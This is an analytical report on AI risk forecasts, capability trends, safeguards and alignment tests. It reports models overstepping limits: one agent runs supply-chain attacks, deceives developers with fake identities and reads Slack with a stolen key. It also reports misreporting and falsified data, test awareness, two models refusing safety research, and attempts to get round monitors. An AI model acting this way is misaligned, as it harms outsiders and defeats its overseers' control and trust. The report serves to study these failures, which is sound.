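This is a serious objection to any forecast that only extends the charts. It is weaker against people who mainly worry that an agent will break out of a test, because an agent that fails at most long research projects might still do so. Employees may also give AI harder and messier jobs as it improves, which would hide some of its progress.

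OpenAI's own research also supports the sceptics. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI used a measure similar to METR's and found only a small increase in its rate of progress. The magazine also notes that most people who fear a takeover expect it in a few years, not a few months. Even Mowshowitz, who thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a real possibility and wants more time to prepare, worries that some people are overreacting by treating it as the expected outcome.

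### Why the percentages cannot be compared directly

People often quote these estimates together, as if they were answers to a single question:

| Person | What would happen | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None stated | Over 10% |
| Amodei, in 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | None stated | 25% |
| Christiano | AI takes over | None stated for this figure | Developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can | About 50% |
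| Kokotajlo | AI speeds up its own progress enormously | Three years | None stated | Over 50% |
| Erdil | The same | Three years | None stated | 10–20% |

Only the last two rows describe the same event over the same period. Amodei's figure, which Mint reports, could include disasters that leave most people alive. Christiano's figure applies to a path that he hopes nobody will take. Someone who gives an estimate of 25% may therefore be less worried than someone who gives 10%.

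People use "losing control" to mean different things. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon complained, in a discussion quoted by Mowshowitz, that some people use the phrase as a euphemism for human extinction, while others mean something milder, such as people gradually losing influence.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals, about 15% of those it contacted. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

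Researchers can disagree widely and still have a median answer of 5%. If five researchers answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 25% and 60%, the median is 5% and the average is 18%. In the real survey, a minority gave very high answers, which raised the average to about 16%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

The wording strongly affected the answers. Another group answered a question about the same disaster that counted only cases caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The median doubled to 10%, although it should have been lower because this question left out deliberate misuse. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

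Forecasts of dates were even more sensitive to wording. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. When respondents were asked about every *occupation* instead, the date was 2116. An occupation is mostly a collection of tasks, so a gap of almost 70 years suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast.

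About 68% of these researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of that group still saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. About 70% of respondents wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more than it did at the time. A person can support more safety work without believing that disaster is likely.

A smaller survey by Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gave a similar result. Of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least concerned experts knew the least about such ideas. Learning about the arguments might make people worry, or people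 who already worry might look for them.

Only about 15 of every 100 researchers contacted for the larger survey answered, which leaves room for error. If six of those 15 saw at least a 10% risk, the true share among all 100 could in principle be anywhere from 6% to 91%, depending on the other 85. Neither extreme is plausible, but worried researchers may have been more willing to answer questions about AI's future. The answers also date from before AI agents could do much useful work, and well before the break-in at Hugging Face.

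### How far to trust the insiders

People inside the companies, and the few outsiders given access, know things that survey respondents don't. But many of them joined Anthropic or METR because they already thought AI was dangerous, so their worry is unsurprising. They also know one another well. Mother Jones reports that Cotra and Christiano are married, and that METR has acknowledged "strong social ties" between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. People who share friends and read the same reports can all become alarmed in the same week without much new evidence.

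Employees who own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI have a financial reason to play down dangers that might lead to strict regulation, and that reason grew stronger for Anthropic's staff when its shares began trading. This makes Hubinger's warning more credible. Safety organizations depend partly on donors who believe the danger is large, so their staff have some reason to emphasize it. METR takes no money from the AI companies but depends on them for access.

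An anonymous survey of randomly chosen employees at the frontier companies would avoid some of these problems. The questions would have to specify an event and a date, and an outside body would have to run the survey so that staff could answer without worrying about their managers or their shares. It would still miss what employees don't know, but it would show whether the people who spoke to Mills were typical of their colleagues.

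## Measured trends in capability and in safeguards

A survey of AI companies' employees would show only what they believe. Several organizations publish a trend line for what AI systems can do, but there are only scattered measurements of how well people can restrain them, and most of these concern the filters that stop people from misusing a model.

### How long a task can AI complete?

Test scores are a poor guide to long-run progress because models soon get almost every question right. Researchers then write a harder test, and nobody can compare a score of 60% on the new one with 95% on the old. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR solved this by ranking tasks by how long they take a skilled person, which puts very different tests on one scale. One of the tests METR combined contains snippets of software work that take 1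 to 30 seconds, and another contains problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours.

METR gives each model the tasks and fits an S-shaped curve to the results, with success falling as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through a stated success rate, usually 50%. In symbols, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

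*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *k* describes how quickly success falls off. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. These horizons measure how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model runs. The two figures imply a *k* of about 0.58. If the curve holds further out, the model would be 95% reliable only on tasks that take a person about two minutes. A five-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that someone can leave the model to do an afternoon's work unsupervised.

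In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the capabilities of 14 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The table gives some of its results and a later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from Understanding AI.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
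| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | Not given |

The time horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. The 196-day rate amounts to a bit less than fourfold growth in a year, and the 89-day rate to seventeenfold growth.

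Some of this speed depends on METR's choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2024 is 89 days on its new set of tasks, compared with 109 days on the older one. Switching sets cut the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper. METR considers the new set an improvement, and it may well be, but another reasonable set would give a different doubling time.

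The bigger problem is that METR has been running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those and estimated the rest. METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the task set had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. A test can locate a model's limit only if the model fails often enough. Otherwise it can show that the model has passed a certain level, but not by how much.

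Longer tasks are slow and expensive to create because somebody has to spend days doing each one to find out how long it takes. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's newest evaluations of public models in a post titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They concluded that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

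Ramez Naam's complaint that test tasks are tidier than real work applies to the whole series. Naam adds that METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and that an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster. An AI system with a twelve-hour horizon might therefore match little more than an hour of such an expert's work. He also finds that the length of task AI could handle inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than in the usual forecasts. If he is right, task length is rising, but more slowly than the trend line shows, at least for the kind of work that matters most to a feedback loop.

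### The Epoch index and the British cyber tests

One way around the shortage of long tasks is to combine many tests, as Epoch AI does in its *Epoch Capabilities Index*. The index places models on a single scale, so people can compare them even if they were evaluated on different tests. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026; roughly, "OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own"), Epoch estimates frontier progress at 14 points a year since late 2024.

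Naam gives a rule of thumb for converting points on this index into task length. Among the models METR had measured, the 80% time horizon doubled with about every five points. At that rate, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or roughly sevenfold growth. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organization 80,000 Hours, applied the same method to Anthropic's internal version of the index and estimated that the most powerful models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. He was extrapolating from shorter tasks, and the relationship might not hold at that length.

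The UK AI Security Institute measures cyber ability, a narrower skill that is closer to what people fear. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. Models completed about half of the institute's apprentice-level tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. The report came out months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it is more useful as a record of 2024 and 2025 than as a guide to the current pace.

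All three series rise, and none shows the plateau that some sceptics expected. Their doubling times range from 89 days for METR's software tasks since 2024 to eight months for cyber tasks. Some of that gap is a real difference between skills, and some comes from the tasks each group had available.

### What is known about safeguards over time

The same British report gives the best-known figure on safeguards, the time the Institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a method of getting past a model's safeguards for a whole range of harmful requests. For requests about biological weapons, the experts needed about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later, at least a fortyfold increase.

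This is good news about misuse, and it shows that a company can make its safeguards much stronger if it works at it. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and the experts eventually got past the safeguards of every system they tested. Seven hours is a long time for a casual user but not for a hostile government, and anyone who finds a jailbreak can share it with people who would never have found it themselves.

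How hard the Institute had to work also varied widely with the company, the kind of request, and how much effort the developer had put into protecting that model. A company might have strong safeguards on questions about viruses but almost none on questions about fraud. An average across companies would hide this variation. It would also be the wrong measure, because someone who wants help with a weapon can choose the capable model with the weakest filter.

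The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote with Yoshua Bengio as chair, reaches a similar judgement on safeguards to the Institute's. Drawing harmful answers out of models has become harder, but users can still sometimes do it by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces.

The report's findings on testing are less encouraging. It finds that reliable safety testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Results from before release also don't reliably predict how a system will behave once people are using it. This limits what can be concluded from every number in this section. If tests are becoming less reliable, a safeguard that gets the same score two years running may have become weaker in practice without the data showing it.

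Misuse filters are also only one part of control. No one publishes a yearly series on whether people could notice that an agent had left its assigned task, or stop it in time. METR came closest to proposing one in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), when it planned regular assessments of whether the frontier industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of loss of control. It intended to assess each company rather than each model, and then combine the results. A series of expert judgements like this would be less satisfying than a doubling time, but it may be the best anyone can do.

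### Papers and people working on safety

The effort that goes into control can be counted, even if control itself can't be measured. Using an automatic classifier to identify safety papers, the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated that safety research made up about 2% of AI papers published between 2017 and 2022. The estimate leaves out companies' unpublished research and ends before ChatGPT could have affected many papers. Goldstein's figure of about 1,100 safety researchers worldwide is more recent, but it covers only one point in time, so it can't show whether their number is keeping pace with AI capability.

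OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that the company's documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. This was the largest absolute increase of any major research area at the company. It came partly from new hires and partly from researchers who moved from other work, and growth sped up significantly after the Hugging Face break-in.

At that pace, safety work at OpenAI would double in about ten months. But the figure covers only documented work, and people may record more hours under safety once their managers care about it. It also gives the growth in safety work but not its share of the total, so a team that grew 77 per cent from a tiny base could still be tiny.

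OpenAI's figures allow one comparison in roughly similar units, since agents' work for researchers and human work on safety are both measured in working time. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) (roughly, "OpenAI revealed that its AI agents already complete almost half of research tasks without human help") reports that by October each of the company's researchers was running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. Human work on safety did not quite double in eight months.

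People at OpenAI are looking at a much smaller fraction of what its agents do than they were in spring, unless the agents and software that help with oversight have improved a great deal. This does not necessarily mean that supervision has fallen to a sixth of its earlier level, because most of what agents do is harmless and needs little checking, safety researchers use agents too, and software can do some of the monitoring.

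### Why the ratio of two growth rates means little

Suppose, hypothetically, that capability doubles every four months and some measure of control doubles every eight. After a year, capability is 8 times its starting level and control is about 2.8 times its starting level. The ratio of capability to control has grown by a factor of about 2.8, which sounds like proof that control is falling behind.

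Whether capability exceeds what safeguards can control depends on two things that the growth rates don't measure. One is how far control is ahead at the start. Capability can be compared to a river that is 1 metre deep and rising at the faster rate, and control to a flood wall that is raised at the slower rate. If the wall starts at 10 metres, then after a year the river is 8 metres deep and the wall is 28 metres high. If the wall starts at 2 metres, the river overflows it after eight months, even though the growth rates are the same.

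Measurements of AI capability and of safeguards can't be compared directly. A time horizon measures capability by how many hours a programmer would need to do the tasks an AI can complete, and a jailbreak figure measures safeguards by how many hours an attacker needs to get past them. No one knows how many hours of jailbreak resistance would make an AI with a given time horizon safe, so these figures can't be used to calculate whether or when capability will outpace safeguards.

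Comparing the growth rates of safeguards and capability can be badly misleading, as the real figures show. Between the two models the British institute tested, the time needed to find a jailbreak rose at least fortyfold in six months. A time horizon that doubles every 89 days grows about fourfold in the same period. This tenfold difference does not show that control is outpacing capability, and nobody at the Institute claims that it does. The more resistant model could still be jailbroken within a day's work.

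The choice of measure can reverse the comparison between capability and safeguards. The same year of frontier progress, in mostly the same models, is "14 points" on Epoch's index and "seven times" on METR's scale. Someone could make control look hopeless by comparing the sevenfold growth with, for example, a safeguard score that rose from 80% to 90%, or make it look fine by noting that the same rise halved the failure rate.

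A fixed level to compare against would help, and companies have begun to set some. Anthropic's safety framework, for instance, includes a threshold meant to give early warning of risk from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. A disagreement like this is more informative than a ratio because it is about whether a particular model has passed a particular threshold.

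### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, alarmed many researchers that month. Four METR researchers worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

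METR had unusual access. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training efficiency, internal surveys, spending on agents and records of who had contributed what. It also interviewed about 15 key staff.

The main public estimate comes from METR, which found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In a less precise overall judgement, METR thought that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. A year of progress at the earlier rate would take a little over nine months at 1.3 times the speed and four months at 3 times. The difference matters for planning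 safety work, but the study can't establish which rate is correct.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) (roughly, "Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI") reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI, and called that figure very uncertain too. On the simplest reading, a company now working at twice its old speed would be working at 1.2 times that speed without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It was told that AI mostly assisted researchers and rarely contributed on its own, though there were signs that this would change soon.

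Anthropic's own staff gave much higher numbers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated these quick polls on the company's chat system as very weak evidence, but they don't contradict a doubling. Suppose a project takes twelve months, six of human work and six of waiting for training runs. If AI makes the people 12 times as fast, their work takes two weeks, but the project still takes six and a half months, so it goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

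The same example shows why METR looked for bottlenecks, since waiting would be the bottleneck in that project. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power over the next twelve months. But its view changed several times during the study as it learned more, and it said it was not confident in the result.

The public can check very little of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing exactly what drove the speed-up was commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

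This reason is fair, because a recipe for faster AI would be dangerous in the hands of a careless rival, but it is also convenient, because the recipe would be worth a lot of money to Anthropic. Mowshowitz suspects that the hidden evidence is stronger than what METR could publish, but METR itself says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together.

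Two things count in the report's favour. METR had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because discoveries usually get harder and progress depends heavily on computing power, but most of the staff on the project came to accept that one was happening. The report also criticised Anthropic, which hosted the research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the company's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration". However, Mother Jones reports that one co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project. The co-author declined it, and METR has since tightened its rules so that anyone in that position would have to step aside.

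METR also says its estimate of the acceleration could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to verify, so it may overstate progress on other tasks. Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. But some growth rates had risen again very recently, and the index had sometimes understated how much a new model could do in practice, so the true acceleration might also be higher.

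### OpenAI's study of itself

OpenAI published its report on 18 November, thirteen days after METR's. It extended OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". The November report has no outside author, but it contains far more numbers.

From March to October, the share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and OpenAI warns that changes in those choices may explain part of the gain. Even with the same model, the success rate would rise if researchers had learned what agents are good at, and fall if they assigned harder tasks.

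Success depends heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one, 29% of those that involved building environments to train and evaluate models, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The 29% figure is discouraging for anyone who hopes AI will soon do most of the work of safety testing, because testers lack good evaluation environments. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person a long time to correct.

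Even so, researchers value the agents. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used $23,000 or more. In answer to separate questions, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its people, to keep the agents for three months. Employees don't pay for the agents themselves, so the spending is better evidence of enthusiasm than of value for money.

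People still supplied most of the ideas. Researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited humans with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. Some of them said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the report, in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent. One said that his main idea started working well only after the agent suggested a change.

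Despite all this help, OpenAI found only a small increase in the pace of progress. On its internal version of Epoch's index, its models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, 1.17 times Epoch's figure of 14 points a year for the frontier since late 2024. The corresponding ratio for Anthropic was 1.9.

### Why the two results may differ

The two ratios use different baselines. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, back to March 2024. OpenAI's 16.4 points are compared with Epoch's figure for the best models from any developer, which covers a later period that overlaps with OpenAI's own. If AI was already speeding up research in early 2025, OpenAI's baseline includes some of that speedup, so the comparison will show less acceleration than one with a slower period would.

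Anthropic was also catching up for part of the time, as Naam points out. Suppose the frontier advances by 14 points a year, and a company has been advancing at the same rate. If the company then starts a year 7 points behind the frontier and ends level, it gains 21 points, or 1.5 times its old rate, even though the frontier hasn't accelerated. OpenAI was nearer the frontier and had less ground to make up. Catching up can't go on forever, so if it explains much of the 1.9, Anthropic's rate should soon fall back.

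METR's speed-up figure was higher than the 1.7 times given in the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. These models strengthened the result, which is a reason not to dismiss it as catch-up. However, the result also depends heavily on a few data points at the end of the line.

The companies themselves may differ. Perhaps Anthropic has found better ways to use AI in its research, or OpenAI's pauses in training during the summer and autumn held its number down. Neither company has released enough information for an outsider to tell.

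Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that training compute was not responsible, but these findings can both be true because a company can also hire more people and buy more computing power for experiments. Imas and Garicano's analysis leaves open how much of the gain came from AI.

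Whether spending or AI drove the acceleration matters for control. If it was spending, progress should slow when investors stop increasing their spending, which would give safety researchers some time. If it was AI, the next models could accelerate progress further without anyone spending more. To distinguish between the two explanations, both companies would have to calculate the same index from the same starting date, include their unreleased models, and report their spending on people and experiments alongside it.

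## Controlled tests of how models behave

To study whether models follow rules when breaking one would help them finish a job, researchers build a situation in which a model could misbehave, run it many times and count how often the model does. Even a perfect measure of acceleration would not show this, because it would cover only what models can do.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether the flight-booking agent stays within its spending cap. She builds a fake airline website where every seat costs more than the cap and a weakness in the payment page would let the agent overspend. If the old model exploits the weakness in 60 of 1,000 runs and the new one in 20, the new one behaves better in that situation. She can use the same test to compare two ways of training the same model. But she can't conclude that the new agent will overspend on 2% of real bookings, because most real bookings don't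 combine fares above the cap with a way to overspend.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of this kind, which OpenAI built after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which a model proves its success by retrieving a hidden "flag". It then planted another flag in a neighbouring system that the model had no permission to attack. At its highest reasoning setting, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden system in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of runs.

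### Astra in the British simulation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a different test and got the opposite ranking. It placed a pre-release version of Astra in a simulated hacking exercise where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet, so no real system was at risk. AISI counted supply-chain attacks on software outside the exercise. In these attacks, an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people will install.

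Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. When it received an automated reply with the instruction to use its best judgement, it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

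AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such activity. The result is evidence about Astra's alignment, but it doesn't show how often an attack would get past the safeguards on the public product.

Completing a supply-chain attack also takes skill, so a weaker model might have been just as willing and failed, which could explain part of the rise. Skill probably doesn't explain all of it, because AISI also saw more unsanctioned activity of other kinds from Astra, including some that isn't difficult, such as posting a comment from a fake account.

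The exact rate is less certain than the ranking. OpenAI's system card, published more than three weeks before AISI's own account, reports that AISI counted 60 attacks in 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access. It is unclear why this differs from 29.2%. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 in 500.

This last result suggests that Astra mostly assumed it could do anything it hadn't been told not to do. OpenAI similarly says that its coding agents tend to assume an action is allowed unless somebody has clearly prohibited it. Clearer instructions therefore help a great deal, but people who give work to agents can't list every forbidden act.

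The results of the two tests can both be correct. OpenAI's training penalized cheating and unauthorized actions, and Astra may have learned to leave a neighbouring system alone without learning to do the same with strangers' software. OpenAI warns that its test covers only two planted services during unusually hard exercises. A claim that one model is "better aligned" than another therefore means little unless readers know which tests it is based on.

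### Tests on which newer models did better

Most of the published comparisons favour Astra. In the table, the supply-chain figures are AISI's, as reported by Help Net Security, and the others come from OpenAI's system card. Lower figures are better in every row.

| What the model did | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted, forbidden system | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
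| Looked for a way round a warning or an access restriction | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Retried or got round an action that a safety monitor had blocked | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome in simulated office work, with default instructions | OpenAI | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Received a serious flag in replayed coding tasks | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
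| Completed a supply-chain attack on outsiders | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The replayed coding tasks are the closest to ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given its coding agent, Codex, and removed the last turn of each conversation. Each model then wrote a new last turn, while another model simulated the responses of the software tools. A monitor graded the behaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Sol received 73 flags at that grade and Astra 34. Neither received a 4, the grade for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

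In one of Astra's 34 cases, a user asked it to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret access key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages. This is overeager debugging more than rebellion, but an employee who did the same would be in trouble. Astra was also flagged more often than Sol for searching out passwords and keys, although most other categories improved.

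In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, trained models to reason about rules against covert action before acting. Covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding it from the user, fell sharply in their tests. Apollo's 2026 tests of Astra again found little deception. In a simulated study of AI welfare, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When the prompt explained what harm the false data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. These results show that deception rates can fall while capability rises, but they don't show that the 2025 method was responsible, because Astra's training differed from that of earlier models in many ways.

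The improvement did not continue in the models after GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left out known obstacles when it reported on its work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz argues that flat scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading and the problem harder, though the scores cannot show whether that expectation is correct.

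Anthropic's results are also mixed. After its models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic examined their reasoning and found that biased reasoning had become less common across its released models over time. It suspects that better training environments are the reason. Yet in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because the breaches had made the company less certain. Three weeks later, Anthropic kept the estimate at "low" for Claude Opus 5.5.

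### Can AI repair AI?

The most encouraging experiment tested whether AI can speed up safety research as well as other work. In August 2026 Anthropic gave Claude ten alignment failures to fix in other models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and complying with jailbreaks. Claude worked as an automated researcher, trying training methods and measuring the results.

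Claude found methods that improved the scores for all ten failures without making the models less capable. A model can improve on a test by learning that test, so Anthropic also used tests it had held back and a tool called Petri, which simulates long conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. The best methods passed those too, and also worked on models about four and a half times larger than the ones Claude had practised on.

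Anthropic compared how Claude and experienced human researchers did on deception, measuring how much of the gap to a perfect score each one's method closed. Claude's method closed 85% of the gap, and the researchers' method closed 20%. If a model started at 60 points out of 100, Claude's method would raise it to 94 and the researchers' method would raise it to 68.

This is a large step from March, when *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) showed that an automated agent could reduce a few specific failures such as sycophancy and political bias. It partly answers the worry that AI will speed up capability work and leave safety work behind. But people had already identified all ten failures and built tests for them, so the experiment is much weaker evidence about failures that nobody has noticed. The gap between today's models and a superintelligence would also be far greater than a four-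 or fivefold difference in size.

Companies that automate safety research will probably use many agents at once. This may itself cause a problem, because Anthropic has found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do.

### How realistic are the situations?

A common complaint about these experiments is that they are unrealistic, because real tasks don't contain forbidden flags. People behave oddly in contrived situations, and models may too. Testers have reduced this problem and can measure by how much.

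In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, though two Claude models often refused to help with safety research. To check the realism of the tests, they asked models to tell the simulated transcripts from records of real use, and reported that no tested model could do so reliably. OpenAI ran a similar check on its replayed coding tasks. When a language model judge had to pick the genuine record from a pair, it picked Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time. A perfect simulation would score 50%, so this one was good but detectable.

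AISI also modelled its supply-chain test on real cases in which AI agents had attacked open-source software. This answers the objection that the scenario is far-fetched, but tests built this way can only be written after an incident has happened. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the breaches later revealed. It has since added tests for such misalignment, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. In this case, artificial tests had made the models look safer than they were, whereas critics usually complain that such tests exaggerate the danger.

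### Models that notice the test

Good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere if the model detected that it was being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and usually measure it by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested.

Models increasingly show signs of being aware that they are being tested. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental OpenAI training run, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed still more signs of awareness than its predecessor. Apollo found them in 41.1% of Astra's runs at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% of Astra's runs at the maximum setting. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" either way. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, adds that the true rate of awareness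 may be higher, because Astra writes down less of its thinking than earlier models.

One check is to discard the runs in which a model mentions being tested. OpenAI did this with its replayed coding tasks, where such remarks appeared in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's. Among the remaining tasks, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, a slightly larger reduction than when all runs were counted. So the awareness Astra expressed doesn't explain its improvement, though unexpressed awareness still might.

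Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered that AISI's simulation might be fake, and sometimes spotted real mistakes in it. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nobody can be hurt, the 29.2% figure is weak evidence of how it would act in the real world. AISI can't rule this out. But models from other developers had wrongly described parts of real systems as simulated before acting outside their limits, so a model that attacks only what it believes is fake could still do harm when it is wrong.

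### When written reasoning reveals less

Testers have relied on chain-of-thought monitoring partly because it can show why a model did something. If an agent fails at a safety task, its written reasoning might show whether it was incapable or holding back, even when its actions alone don't.

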